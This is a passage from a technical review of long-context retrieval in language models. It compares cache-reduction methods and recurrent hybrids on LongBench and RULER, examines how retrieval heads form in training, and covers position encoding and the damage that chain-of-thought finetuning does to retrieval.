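| DuReader | 6.5 → 4.4 (−32%) | 32.9 → 20.3 (−38%) | 20.1 → 12.1 (−40%) | 28.7 → 15.0 (−48%) |
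| GovReport | 27.1 → 21.1 (−22%) | 34.9 → 24.8 (−29%) | 28.8 → 22.8 (−21%) | 32.2 → 25.8 (−20%) |
| QMSum | 20.8 → 19.9 (−4%) | 25.4 → 21.3 (−16%) | 23.3 → 21.4 (−8%) | 22.4 → 20.2 (−10%) |
| MultiNews | 26.0 → 24.2 (−7%) | 27.7 → 26.0 (−6%) | 27.0 → 25.4 (−6%) | 27.6 → 26.2 (−5%) |
| TREC | 64.0 → 61.0 (−5%) | 76.0 → 65.0 (−14%) | 73.5 → 66.0 (−10%) | 73.5 → 66.5 (−10%) |
| TriviaQA | 83.6 → 82.8 (−1%) | 89.1 → 86.7 (−3%) | 90.6 → 86.4 (−5%) | 92.9 → 91.1 (−2%) |
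| SAMSum | 41.3 → 38.9 (−6%) | 47.3 → 40.4 (−15%) | 41.9 → 40.1 (−4%) | 45.7 → 43.6 (−5%) |
| Passage count | 2.9 → 2.1 (−28%) | 5.0 → 3.5 (−30%) | 3.6 → 3.5 (−3%) | 12.0 → 11.5 (−4%) |
| Passage retrieval (English) | 7.5 → 4.0 (−47%) | 98.5 → 46.0 (−53%) | 72.0 → 70.7 (−2%) | 68.5 → 68.0 (−1%) |
| LCC | 60.6 → 59.0 (−3%) | 60.4 → 52.8 (−13%) | 58.1 → 59.7 (+3%) | 41.6 → 41.9 (+1%) |
| RepoBench-P | 54.9 → 52.2 (−5%) | 62.1 → 47.9 (−23%) | 51.3 → 54.2 (+6%) | 69.7 → 67.1 (−4%) |

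In Mistral-7B, passage retrieval loses the most by a wide margin, followed by DuReader, where the model answers a search query from 20 Chinese documents. Passage retrieval also has the largest relative loss in LLaMA-2-7B, but this model was close to guessing from the start. Its score fell from the equivalent of 15 right answers to 8, when guessing would give between 6 and 7. Subtracting the chance score raises the relative loss from 47% to 84%, because such percentages are unstable when scores are near chance.

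In the LLaMA-3 models, by contrast, passage retrieval is among the least affected tasks. It ranks 14th of the 16 tasks by relative loss in the 8-billion-parameter model and 15th in the larger one. Both models lose most on DuReader, Qasper and MultiFieldQA.

Mistral's streaming scores may also contain an error. On nine of the 16 tasks, they match to the decimal Mistral's scores for MiniCache, a different method that merges the caches of neighbouring layers. No other model in the comparison shows this pattern, and two unrelated methods are unlikely to match this often by chance. The passage retrieval scores do differ (46.0 and 45.1), but the best evidence for the claim comes from a row that may be partly wrong.

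### Why LLaMA-3 loses so little

The last 1,020 tokens of a passage retrieval prompt contain the summary, the instructions and about two of the 30 passages. A model that could use only these passages would answer correctly about 10% of the time, including lucky guesses. Mistral scored 46.0 and the LLaMA-3 models scored about 70 with streaming attention in every layer, so information from much earlier in the prompt must have affected their answers.

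The order of operations can explain this. In LightTransfer, a layer first processes the whole prompt with full attention and only then discards most of its cache. Zhang and colleagues do not describe this step for the version with streaming in every layer, but the scores suggest that it worked the same way. The answer then develops as follows:

1. While reading the prompt, the last tokens can attend to all 30 passages. Their vectors may already contain the label of the right one.
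2. The output at the last prompt token gives the first token of the answer, which is probably just the word "Paragraph".
3. To write the number, the model has only the shortened cache. This cache still includes the last prompt tokens, so the model can copy the label from there if it has already found it.

The test therefore measures how much a model still depends on the text once it has started to answer. A recurrent layer affects the model earlier. It replaces attention while the model processes the prompt, so the last tokens never have direct access to the passages through that layer. Passage retrieval could work when the cache is cut late and still fail in a recurrent hybrid.

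Some of the gap between Mistral and LLaMA-3 might come from how they tokenize numbers. Mistral's tokenizer splits "17" into two digits, while LLaMA-3's treats it as one token, and 21 of the 30 labels have two digits. Mistral therefore has to produce more of its answer with the shortened cache. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A late cut should reduce accuracy more on long answers, because the model has to keep referring to the input while it writes. This fits the losses on DuReader, which allows answers of up to 128 tokens, and GovReport, which allows up to 512. It does not explain the losses on Qasper and MultiFieldQA, where most answers are short.

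Truncation also affects the results, because LongBench's procedure removes the middle of any prompt that is too long for the model. The original LLaMA-3 models accept about 8,000 tokens, and an average passage retrieval prompt has about 12,000, so truncation would remove roughly a third of the passages. A model that always found the right passage when it was present, and otherwise guessed among the missing labels, would score about 70. Every LLaMA-3 score on this task, with any method, lies between 64.1 and 72.0. Full attention probably could not have done much better than streaming attention because the missing passages limited both.

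The same problem is worse for LLaMA-2, whose 4,000-token window holds only a third of the prompt. Mistral scored 98.5, so it received almost all of the passages. It provides the fairest test of passage retrieval among the four models if we exclude the doubtful entries in its row.

### Keeping half of the layers

When LightTransfer kept full attention in half of Mistral's layers, passage retrieval recovered to 97.5. SqueezeAttention, which divides a fixed amount of cache unevenly among the layers, scored 89.0 with the same total reduction. On most other tasks that depend on distant text, SqueezeAttention lost more:

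| Mistral-7B | Full attention | SqueezeAttention | LightTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieval | 98.5 | 89.0 (−10%) | 97.5 (−1%) |
| Qasper | 40.5 | 30.4 (−25%) | 41.0 (+1%) |
| MuSiQue | 29.1 | 21.0 (−28%) | 27.5 (−5%) |
| MultiFieldQA | 53.4 | 38.4 (−28%) | 53.6 (0%) |
| DuReader | 32.9 | 18.6 (−43%) | 32.3 (−2%) |

Even in Mistral, passage retrieval has the ninth-largest relative loss of the 16 tasks under a moderate reduction with SqueezeAttention. It may need only a limited amount of attention to work well and collapse once that is gone, while the question-answering tasks decline more gradually.

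With LightTransfer, LLaMA-3-8B scored 67.0 on passage retrieval, slightly less than with streaming attention in every layer, though the difference is small enough to be noise. Its Qasper score rose only from 17.5 to 18.3, still far below the original 32.8, even though half of the layers had full attention again.

These comparisons all change how much attention or cache remains, but the claim is about which layers keep attention when their number is fixed. Zhang and colleagues did compare LightTransfer with two other ways of choosing the same number of layers in LLaMA-3-8B. The best and worst of the three methods differed by 3.7 points on HotpotQA, 2.8 on MuSiQue and 3.6 on NarrativeQA. They did not report passage retrieval results.

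The effects appear larger in a comparison with methods that select individual heads. Four methods reduced a long-context version of LLaMA-3-8B to the same 50% sparsity, and their scores on MultiFieldQA ranged from 27.6 to 53.7. On SAMSum, which asks for summaries of short chats, they ranged only from 39.7 to 41.1. Zhang and colleagues could not reliably reproduce two of the methods, so part of the spread may come from poor setup. The results again omit passage retrieval.

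### Choice of layers in recurrent hybrids

Among the studies with scores by task, the FlashMorph2 experiments come closest to the claim, because they vary only the choice of layers in hybrids with recurrent layers. For Qwen3-1.7B with seven attention layers and Lightning Attention in the other 21, Lan and colleagues report the following scores for hybrids from the five methods they compared with FlashMorph2:

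| Test | Original model | Lowest hybrid | Highest hybrid | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, variable tracking | 95.7 | 0.2 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| RULER, common and frequent words | 77.5 | 44.0 | 64.9 | 20.9 |
| RULER, needle tests | 99.5 | 57.0 | 77.6 | 20.6 |
| FDA | 70.8 | 48.6 | 57.2 | 8.5 |
| RULER, question answering | 46.4 | 37.2 | 45.0 | 7.8 |
| LongBench, code | 41.1 | 36.8 | 42.4 | 5.6 |
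| LongBench, several documents | 13.1 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 4.0 |
| LongBench, examples in the prompt | 66.0 | 55.4 | 59.2 | 3.8 |
| LongBench, summarisation | 18.5 | 19.9 | 21.1 | 1.2 |
| LongBench, one document | 26.2 | 20.1 | 21.2 | 1.1 |

The choice of layers affects variable tracking most, a task in which the model follows a chain of assignments. With Gated DeltaNet in place of Lightning Attention, variable tracking scores again varied most, from 53.2% to 68.1%.

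Conversion substantially lowered scores on questions about a single document, but the choice of which layers kept attention made little difference. Every hybrid with Lightning Attention lost at least 5 of the original 26.2 points. The LightTransfer comparison could not have separated the effect of removing attention from the effect of choosing which layers keep it.

Lan and colleagues used 14 LongBench tasks, three from each of four groups and two from the code group. They used none from the synthetic group, which includes passage retrieval, so their results cannot show where it would rank. The results do show that other tasks depend strongly on the choice of layers, so anyone claiming that passage retrieval depends on it most would have to find an even larger effect in the same hybrids.

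### Models that cannot do the task at all

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report results on all 21 LongBench tasks in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. They trained models with 0.22 and 0.66 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens. At each size, they compared a model that uses full attention in every layer with a hybrid in which every second layer has a sliding window of 128 tokens. A variant of the hybrid has no position encoding in its full-attention layers. The study also includes recurrent hybrids, but doesn't report LongBench results for them.

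No model could do passage retrieval. English scores ranged from 3.5 to 4.8 and Chinese scores from 3.6 to 5.1, all close to the 3.3 expected from guessing. Needle tests gave a very different picture for inputs of up to 16,000 tokens:

| Model | RULER needle tests | Passage retrieval (English) | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22B, full attention | 36.0 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 0.22B, hybrid | 49.6 | 3.7 | 15.9 |
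| 0.22B, hybrid without position encoding | 67.8 | 4.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.66B, full attention | 67.1 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| 0.66B, hybrid | 65.9 | 3.7 | 17.5 |
| 0.66B, hybrid without position encoding | 82.3 | 3.8 | 19.0 |

The best model found needles 82.3% of the time but could not tell which paragraph a summary described, so passage retrieval requires abilities that needle tests do not measure. One may be matching by meaning, and another is following the instruction. These are base models, which Qiao and colleagues note cannot follow instructions well enough to answer directly. The larger full-attention model scored 0.0 on TriviaQA but 69.0 on TREC, which also suggests trouble with the form of the answer. When every model scores at chance, changing the attention layers cannot lower the score further.

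Other studies of small recurrent models leave out passage retrieval. In *Neural Attention Search Linear*, Deng, Winje and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 800 million parameters on 50 billion tokens and tested them on the evenly distributed version of LongBench. Their main results cover 11 of its 13 tasks, omitting passage retrieval and passage count. Their hybrid has 5 attention layers and 17 Gated DeltaNet layers. The LongBench scores below are for inputs under 4,000 tokens.

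| Test | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Hybrid | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 22.7 | 17.7 | 31.1 | 43.5 |
| SWDE | 34.5 | 32.9 | 54.6 | 58.4 |
| HotpotQA | 7.4 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Qasper | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| MultiFieldQA | 14.4 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 9.4 |
| TREC | 24.0 | 6.0 | 41.0 | 18.0 |

The transformer scores almost twice as high as Gated DeltaNet on FDA but less than half as high on HotpotQA. The LongBench questions do not measure recall well in models this weak. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scores 25.5 on HotpotQA without seeing any documents, more than three times the best result in the table. The transformer may also be a poor baseline, since it scores only 3.3% on SQuAD completion, while both purely recurrent models reach about 35%.

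*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) uses RULER and BABILong for its main comparisons of retrieval and tracking in recurrent and sliding-window hybrids. Small models can show some ability on these tests, but neither includes a task like matching a summary to a passage.

### What averages hide

If Mistral-7B lost passage retrieval completely and kept every other ability, its average over the 16 tasks in the LightTransfer study would fall only from 47.6 to about 41.7. Over all 21 LongBench tasks, the average would fall by about 4.5 points. In a study that leaves out passage retrieval, it would not change.

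An average can also hide large losses on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that LightTransfer lowers LongBench scores by less than 1.5% on average across four models. That average includes LLaMA-3-8B's drop on Qasper from 32.8 to 18.3 (44%) and LLaMA-3-70B's drop on DuReader from 28.7 to 20.8.

In recurrent hybrids, gains on some LongBench tasks can cancel losses on others. The hybrid that KL-guided selection produced from Qwen3-1.7B with Lightning Attention lost 40 points on RULER, from 87.7 to 47.6, but less than 2 on LongBench, from 32.4 to 30.8. Its LongBench score fell by 6 points on questions about one document and by 10 on tasks with examples in the prompt, but rose by 5 on questions about several documents and by smaller amounts on summarisation and code. FlashMorph2's hybrid with Gated DeltaNet had a higher LongBench average than the original model, 33.8 against 32.4, although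 its RULER score was 13 points lower.

The original model scored only 13.1 on questions about several documents, half its score on questions about one document, so it may have had trouble giving answers in the expected form. The additional training during conversion could have corrected this. The hybrids' gains on these questions therefore probably do not mean that they read several documents better.

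Prior knowledge also makes the scores harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues asked three models the LongBench questions without the documents. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 31.7 on HotpotQA without them and 51.6 with them. Llama 2 scored 25.5 without them and 25.4 with them, so the documents gave it no measurable help. If such a model loses its long-range attention, its HotpotQA score can't fall much. On passage retrieval, a model without the passages can only guess, so any score well above 3.3 shows that it used them.

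Bai and colleagues warned in 2023 that a few tasks with widely varying scores could dominate an overall ranking, and they recommended reporting scores for each group of tasks separately. *LongBench Pro* (2026) uses longer inputs, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, and divides its 1,500 samples of naturally occurring text into 25 detailed task categories. It criticises synthetic tasks for not representing the complexity of real use. In the recurrent hybrids that Lan and colleagues tested, however, the synthetic tasks in RULER revealed losses that the natural tasks in LongBench barely showed.

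## How training builds or damages retrieval in the remaining attention layers

Two hybrids can keep full attention in the same layers and still differ widely in retrieval. An attention layer can look up the right token only after training has shaped its query and key matrices to pick that token out. The design of the other layers affects how soon this happens, and later finetuning can undo it.

### How retrieval heads form

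Qiao and colleagues trained seven designs from scratch: a full-attention model and six hybrids in which every second layer has full attention. The other layers use sliding windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens in three of the hybrids, and Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet in the other three. Each design came in four sizes, from 15 to 104 million parameters without the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors). Training inputs were 16,000 tokens long. The models were trained on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, or about 10 to 100 billion tokens for the largest size.

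Ordinary training loss is a weak measure of lookup, so the study also used LongPPL, which is perplexity on only the tokens that depend on distant text. A token qualifies if Llama-3.1-8B predicts it well from the whole document but much worse from a short excerpt. In government reports averaging about 13,000 tokens, an average of only 78 tokens per report qualified.

For each design, they fitted the loss and the logarithm of LongPPL with curves of the form

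$$L(N, D) = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The loss curves of all seven designs nearly coincide. The LongPPL curves start far apart, with the 2,048-token window clearly the worst, and approach the same level as training continues.

This convergence is partly a forecast, because the published comparison is for models with 477 million parameters but the fits use models of up to 65 million. At the larger size, Qiao and colleagues trained only the full-attention model and the hybrid with 128-token windows. Models with similar LongPPL may also still differ in how well they look up information. In the RULER needle tests reported earlier, the smaller hybrid with 128-token windows still led full attention by almost 14 points.

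The slow start of the 2,048-token hybrid is called "Large-Window Laziness". If a model can predict most words from the last 2,048 tokens, looking further back rarely reduces its loss, so the full-attention layers receive little training signal for long-range lookup. With a 128-token window, many useful words lie outside the window, and only full attention can reach them. Measurements with Llama-3.1-8B fit this account. Tokens between 512 and 2,048 positions back still had a substantial influence on its predictions, but the influence fell to a flat baseline beyond that.

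Qiao and colleagues also identified the two strongest retrieval heads in each finished hybrid and examined the same heads in earlier checkpoints. In the 2,048-token hybrid, these heads spread their attention widely for much longer, and their query and key weights approached their final values more slowly. In a separate run, the main retrieval head of that hybrid began to receive effective training only after about 1,500 steps, or roughly 1.6 billion tokens at the larger of the two sizes tested. Other heads in the same model were not delayed in this way.

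Retrieval heads formed quickly in the recurrent hybrids, even though a recurrent layer can in principle carry information from any distance. The recurrent layers seem to have carried little information from far back. When the researchers limited them to roughly the last 2,000 to 3,000 tokens at test time, LongPPL barely changed, whereas a similar limit on full attention raised it sharply. They also trained a simple classifier to read the needle, one of eight numbers, from the last token's vector after each layer. In the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, the classifier's accuracy rose from 27.1% before one full-attention layer to 74.4% after it.

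However, the recurrent layers in this study were unusually small. To match the parameter counts of the other designs, Qiao and colleagues removed the short convolutions from Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet and shrank their states. Each Gated DeltaNet head had a 46 × 46 state, about an eighth the size of the 128 × 128 states common in larger models. Layers with more memory might have contributed more.

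### Short windows and recurrent memory

Training with short attention windows can also help recurrent layers learn to remember. Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) studied models with no full attention in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*. Their design, SWAX, alternates sliding-window layers with xLSTM layers, which are gated recurrent layers with a matrix-shaped state. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter versions on 150 billion tokens, using inputs of 16,000 tokens and windows of 128 to 2,048 tokens.

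At 131,000 tokens, models with short windows found a single needle about 30% of the time, and the model with the 2,048-token window almost never did. Averaged over all needle tests and lengths, the model with the 128-token window scored 16 points higher than the one with the 2,048-token window. A model made only of 2,048-token sliding-window layers scored about the same as SWAX with that window, so the recurrent layers in that version of SWAX had apparently learned little long-range recall.

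The explanation resembles the one for hybrids with full attention, except that in these models only the recurrent layers can reach beyond the window. Cabannes and colleagues also tested models that alternate sliding-window attention with full attention, and longer windows again lowered needle scores on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens.

A very short window slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks. SWAX averaged 39.8% on short benchmarks with a 128-token window and 40.9% with a 2,048-token window. To get the benefits of both windows, the researchers randomly chose one for each training batch, then used only the longer one for the last tenth of training. At 7 billion parameters, this raised the needle average to 37.9%, from 29.5% with a fixed 2,048-token window, and the short-benchmark average to 49.5%, from 49.3%. This larger model needed the short window in 75% of batches. With the short window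 in 50% of batches and no final long-window phase, its needle average was 30.8%.

Other long-input tests give a less consistent picture. The scores below are for 1.4-billion-parameter models, grouped by the window used in training:

| Recurrent layer and test | 128 tokens | Random | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM, LongBench | 10.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| xLSTM, BABILong | 4.7 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet, needles with several queries | 40.6 | 40.9 | 28.8 |
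| Gated DeltaNet, LongBench | 9.1 | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet, BABILong | 3.7 | 7.2 | 9.0 |

With Gated DeltaNet, the long window is worst on needle retrieval but best on LongBench and BABILong. All the scores on those two benchmarks are so low that they may reflect abilities other than recall, but they don't support using the shortest window everywhere.

The best window also depends on the stage of training. Liu and colleagues first trained hybrids on 50 billion tokens in inputs of 4,000 tokens, then on another 5 billion in inputs of 32,000. After the first stage, sliding-window hybrids with shorter windows performed better on inputs beyond the training length. In the second stage, widening the window from 128 to 2,048 tokens gave the best long-context results at both sizes tested.

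The second training stage changed the query and key matrices of the sliding-window layers much more than those of the full-attention layers. With the window fixed at 128 tokens, most of this learning went into short-range prediction, and the sliding-window hybrids fell behind recurrent hybrids that they had previously beaten on long inputs. A wider window let the same layers learn longer dependencies. Short windows therefore seem useful while retrieval heads are forming, but they can hurt performance when developers later train the model on longer texts.

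### Position encoding and inputs beyond the training length

Nothing in the basic attention formula tells a head how far away a token is. Most large models add this information with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_t$ is the rotation at position $t$, the score before scaling is

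$$(q_t R_t)(k_s R_s)^\top = q_t R_{t-s} k_s^\top$$

so it depends on the distance $t-s$ and not on the absolute positions.

The pairs rotate at different speeds. In Qwen3-1.7B, the slowest pair would need about five million tokens to complete a turn. Within the model's standard limit of 40,960 tokens, it covers less than 1% of that turn. Longer distances produce angles that the heads were not trained on, so retrieval can fail even though the token is still in the KV cache.

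The alternative, called NoPE for "no position encoding", is to leave out the rotation. A given query and key then produce the same score at any distance. The model still needs some information about word order, and in a hybrid the recurrent layers can supply it because they process tokens in order.

Most hybrids use rotary encoding in their attention layers and no positional encoding (NoPE) in their recurrent layers. Chen and colleagues reversed this in HypeNet, the hybrid design that HALO produces from Qwen3 models, and called the combination HyPE. They reasoned that rotary encoding is safe in recurrent layers because those layers mainly handle nearby tokens, so the total length of the text hardly affects them. Attention layers must work across the whole text, so HypeNet uses NoPE there.

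NoPE does not stop irrelevant tokens from diluting attention as the text grows. HypeNet counters this at test time by multiplying the attention scores at position $t$ by

$$s_t = \log_a(t + a)$$

where Chen and colleagues choose $a$ after training. For the 2-billion-parameter HypeNet, $a$ is 500, and the multiplier rises by about 28% between 16,000 and 256,000 tokens. The lead that a target needs to receive half of a head's attention, about $\ln t$, rises by almost the same proportion. If the target had a large enough lead at the shorter length, the scaling roughly preserves its share of the attention.

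In tests on HypeNet-2B, which HALO had finetuned on inputs of 16,000 tokens, the average scores on three needle tests were:

| Layers with rotary encoding | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent only (HyPE) | 95.9% | 94.1% | 79.9% |
| Recurrent and attention | 95.3% | 67.1% | 19.7% |
| None | 82.3% | 76.1% | 47.9% |

Rotary encoding in the attention layers has almost no effect on retrieval at 4,000 tokens but severely damages it at 128,000. Leaving it out of the recurrent layers lowers the score at every length. The score at 128,000 tokens also fell, to 17.3%, when Chen and colleagues stopped normalising the queries and keys in the recurrent layers.

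HypeNet-2B beats the original Qwen3-1.7B only on very long inputs. When the needle was a 32-digit identifier, HypeNet-2B scored 72.6% at 64,000 tokens, and the original scored 98.4%. At 256,000 tokens, HypeNet-2B scored 48.8%, and the original scored 19.0% even with YaRN, a method for extending rotary encoding to longer inputs. HyPE did better still in models trained from scratch. One with 500 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, scored 93.5% on needle retrieval in inputs 64 times as long as its training inputs.

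Removing rotary encoding from attention also helps retrieval within the training length. In Qiao and colleagues' sliding-window hybrid with 0.66 billion parameters, it raised the score on needle tests with several values from 44.1% to 85.5% without changing the average on short benchmarks. But the score for finding the most frequent words in a list fell from 35.0% to 0.5%, and their smaller model also lost much of its accuracy on this task.

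Liu and colleagues found benefits from NoPE in hybrids with sliding-window layers, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, so the effect does not depend on HALO or on one kind of recurrent layer. In models that combine both kinds of head in the same layer, they found that the NoPE heads more often placed the target among their 64 most heavily weighted tokens, but spread their attention more widely.

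Adding random noise to the NoPE heads lowered RULER and BABILong scores less than adding the same noise to the other heads, even though the NoPE heads seemed to do most of the long-range searching. Liu and colleagues conclude that NoPE heads locate information roughly and the other heads help filter out noise. They tested inputs of only 4,000 tokens and layers with equal numbers of both kinds of head, so the relative importance of the two kinds may differ on long inputs and in hybrids with few attention layers.

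### Damage from finetuning on worked solutions

Developers often finetune models on chain-of-thought data, in which each answer includes a step-by-step solution. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* that this can damage retrieval in converted hybrids. They made their own HypeNet models with HALO's training stages, then finetuned these and Jet-Nemotron-2B, Nvidia's converted hybrid, on worked maths solutions for 100 steps, or about 210 million tokens.

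Finetuning raised HypeNet-9B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 15.3% to 62.3%, but lowered its score for finding a 7-digit number in 256,000 tokens of essays from 67.2% to 9.4%. At 32,000 tokens, finetuning instead raised this retrieval score from 64.2% to 89.0%. The easiest needle test, finding a passkey in repetitive filler, again did not reveal the damage, because the model scored 100% at every length.

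#### The gradient-locality argument

Zhou and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation that starts from how training changes attention. If $e_{t,s}$ is the score that a head at position $t$ gives to an earlier token $s$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial e_{t,s}} = \alpha_{t,s}\, G_t \cdot (v_s - o_t)$$

where $\alpha_{t,s}$ is the attention weight, $v_s$ the token's value, $o_t$ the head's output and $G_t$ the gradient with respect to that output. The argument then has four steps:

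1. A worked solution moves through a series of hidden reasoning states, each of which depends only on the one before. The statistical link between two positions therefore shrinks at least as fast as $\rho^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the distance between them and $\rho$ is a number below 1.
2. The values and gradients have limited size, and $G_t$ averages zero given the text so far, as it would if the model already predicted the data perfectly.
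3. From these assumptions, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the average size of the gradient is at most a constant times $\rho^{\tau}$.
4. Training therefore adjusts the query and key matrices almost entirely to suit nearby tokens, and distant lookups, which use the same matrices, get worse. The value matrix still receives a useful signal from every position.

The third step does not follow because it replaces a limit on the size of an average with a limit on the average size. For example, a quantity that is +1 half the time and −1 the other half averages zero, but its average size is 1. Under the second assumption, the relevant average is zero at every distance, so it cannot decline with distance. Zhou and colleagues also state that the result applies to any training text, so it cannot by itself explain why worked solutions would do more harm than other data.

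The measurements are more convincing than the proof. In HypeNet-2B, the gradients did fall roughly exponentially with distance. In the most affected layer of HypeNet-5B, 25 of 32 heads attended to closer tokens after finetuning than before. Worked solutions also repeat symbols and formulas over longer distances than ordinary prose, which may widen the gap between how far back the model must look and how far back the gradients reach.

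The effect of finetuning on retrieval depended on the data. HypeNet-9B's score for retrieving the 7-digit number at 256,000 tokens rose from 67.2% to 78.4% after finetuning on Tulu-3, a set of instructions and answers. It fell to 22.4% after finetuning on OpenThoughts-3, which also contains step-by-step reasoning. Finetuning alone therefore does not explain the drop. The experiment does not show whether the reasoning steps caused it, because the datasets also differ in subject and style.

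#### Restoring the query and key matrices

The proposed repair, QK-Restore, copies the query and key matrices of the full-attention layers back from the model saved before finetuning and leaves all other weights as they are. It needs no training, but it does need the earlier checkpoint. At 256,000 tokens, the needle scores were:

| Model and needle | Before finetuning | After finetuning | After repair |
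|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-2B, 7-digit number | 56.2% | 41.8% | 40.8% |
| HypeNet-2B, 32-digit identifier | 23.4% | 10.6% | 30.2% |
| HypeNet-5B, 7-digit number | 93.4% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| HypeNet-5B, 32-digit identifier | 75.2% | 65.4% | 76.4% |
| HypeNet-9B, 7-digit number | 67.2% | 9.4% | 19.6% |
| HypeNet-9B, 32-digit identifier | 52.0% | 22.8% | 42.6% |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B, 7-digit number | 22.2% | 11.6% | 7.6% |
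| Jet-Nemotron-2B, 32-digit identifier | 40.6% | 27.8% | 34.0% |

The repair recovers much of the loss on identifiers but little of the loss on the 7-digit number. On the number, HypeNet-9B regains only 10 of the 58 points it lost, and Jet-Nemotron's score falls further. Changes elsewhere in these models must cause much of the remaining loss.

The repair also lowers HypeNet-9B's maths scores, from 62.3% to 59.3% on GSM8K and from 39.8% to 37.6% on MATH500, a harder set of problems. Both scores are still far above their levels before finetuning.

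To find out which matrices matter, Zhou and colleagues restored them separately in HypeNet-2B. The needle scores below are for 128,000 tokens:

| Version | 7-digit number | 32-digit identifier | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 88.0% | 30.4% | 4.7% |
| After finetuning | 48.4% | 7.6% | 34.4% |
| Query and key restored | 83.2% | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Only query restored | 79.0% | 24.4% | 34.2% |
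| Only key restored | 71.6% | 13.2% | 34.2% |
| Only value restored | 36.6% | 15.2% | 32.1% |
| Query and key frozen during finetuning | 76.4% | 23.6% | 33.1% |

At this length, changes to the query and key matrices account for most of the damage. Restoring the query matrix alone achieves much of the recovery, which fits the earlier finding that lookup needs a good query. Freezing both matrices during finetuning also protects retrieval, but slightly less well than letting them change and restoring them afterwards.

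#### Whether full-attention models suffer too

Zhou and colleagues also finetuned three full-attention models and tested them on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. Their results at that length appear below with those of the hybrids after maths finetuning:

| Model | 7-digit number | 32-digit identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 92.6% | 98.6% → 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.6% → 93.8% | 99.6% → 90.8% |
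| Mistral-7B | 90.2% → 59.6% | 81.0% → 4.8% |
| HypeNet-2B | 94.0% → 81.8% | 34.8% → 32.6% |
| HypeNet-5B | 99.8% → 100% | 94.2% → 96.6% |
| HypeNet-9B | 95.8% → 64.2% | 95.0% → 90.0% |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | 91.0% → 28.4% | 48.0% → 33.6% |

Full attention in every layer does not prevent the damage. Mistral-7B loses more on the identifier than any other model in the table, while HypeNet-5B loses nothing at this length. Mistral-7B's score on the identifier also fell at 32,000 tokens, from 99.8% to 65.8%.

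QK-Restore raised Mistral-7B's identifier score at 64,000 tokens only from 4.8% to 5.4%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model had weaker long-context representations to begin with. The gain may also have been small because, in full-attention models such as this one, they restored only the quarter of the layers that mattered most for retrieval and left the finetuned matrices in the rest.

They suggest that the Qwen2.5 models are more stable because they have many attention layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gradients level off at long distances instead of continuing to fall as they do in HypeNet-2B. This is hard to reconcile with their theorem, in which the rate of decline depends only on the training text.

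The comparison does not establish whether hybrids are more vulnerable, because the full-attention models differ from the hybrids in their original training. HypeNet was converted from Qwen3, but Zhou and colleagues did not report the same finetuning on Qwen3. They also tested only converted hybrids, so it remains unknown whether hybrids trained from scratch, such as Qwen3.5, lose retrieval in the same way.
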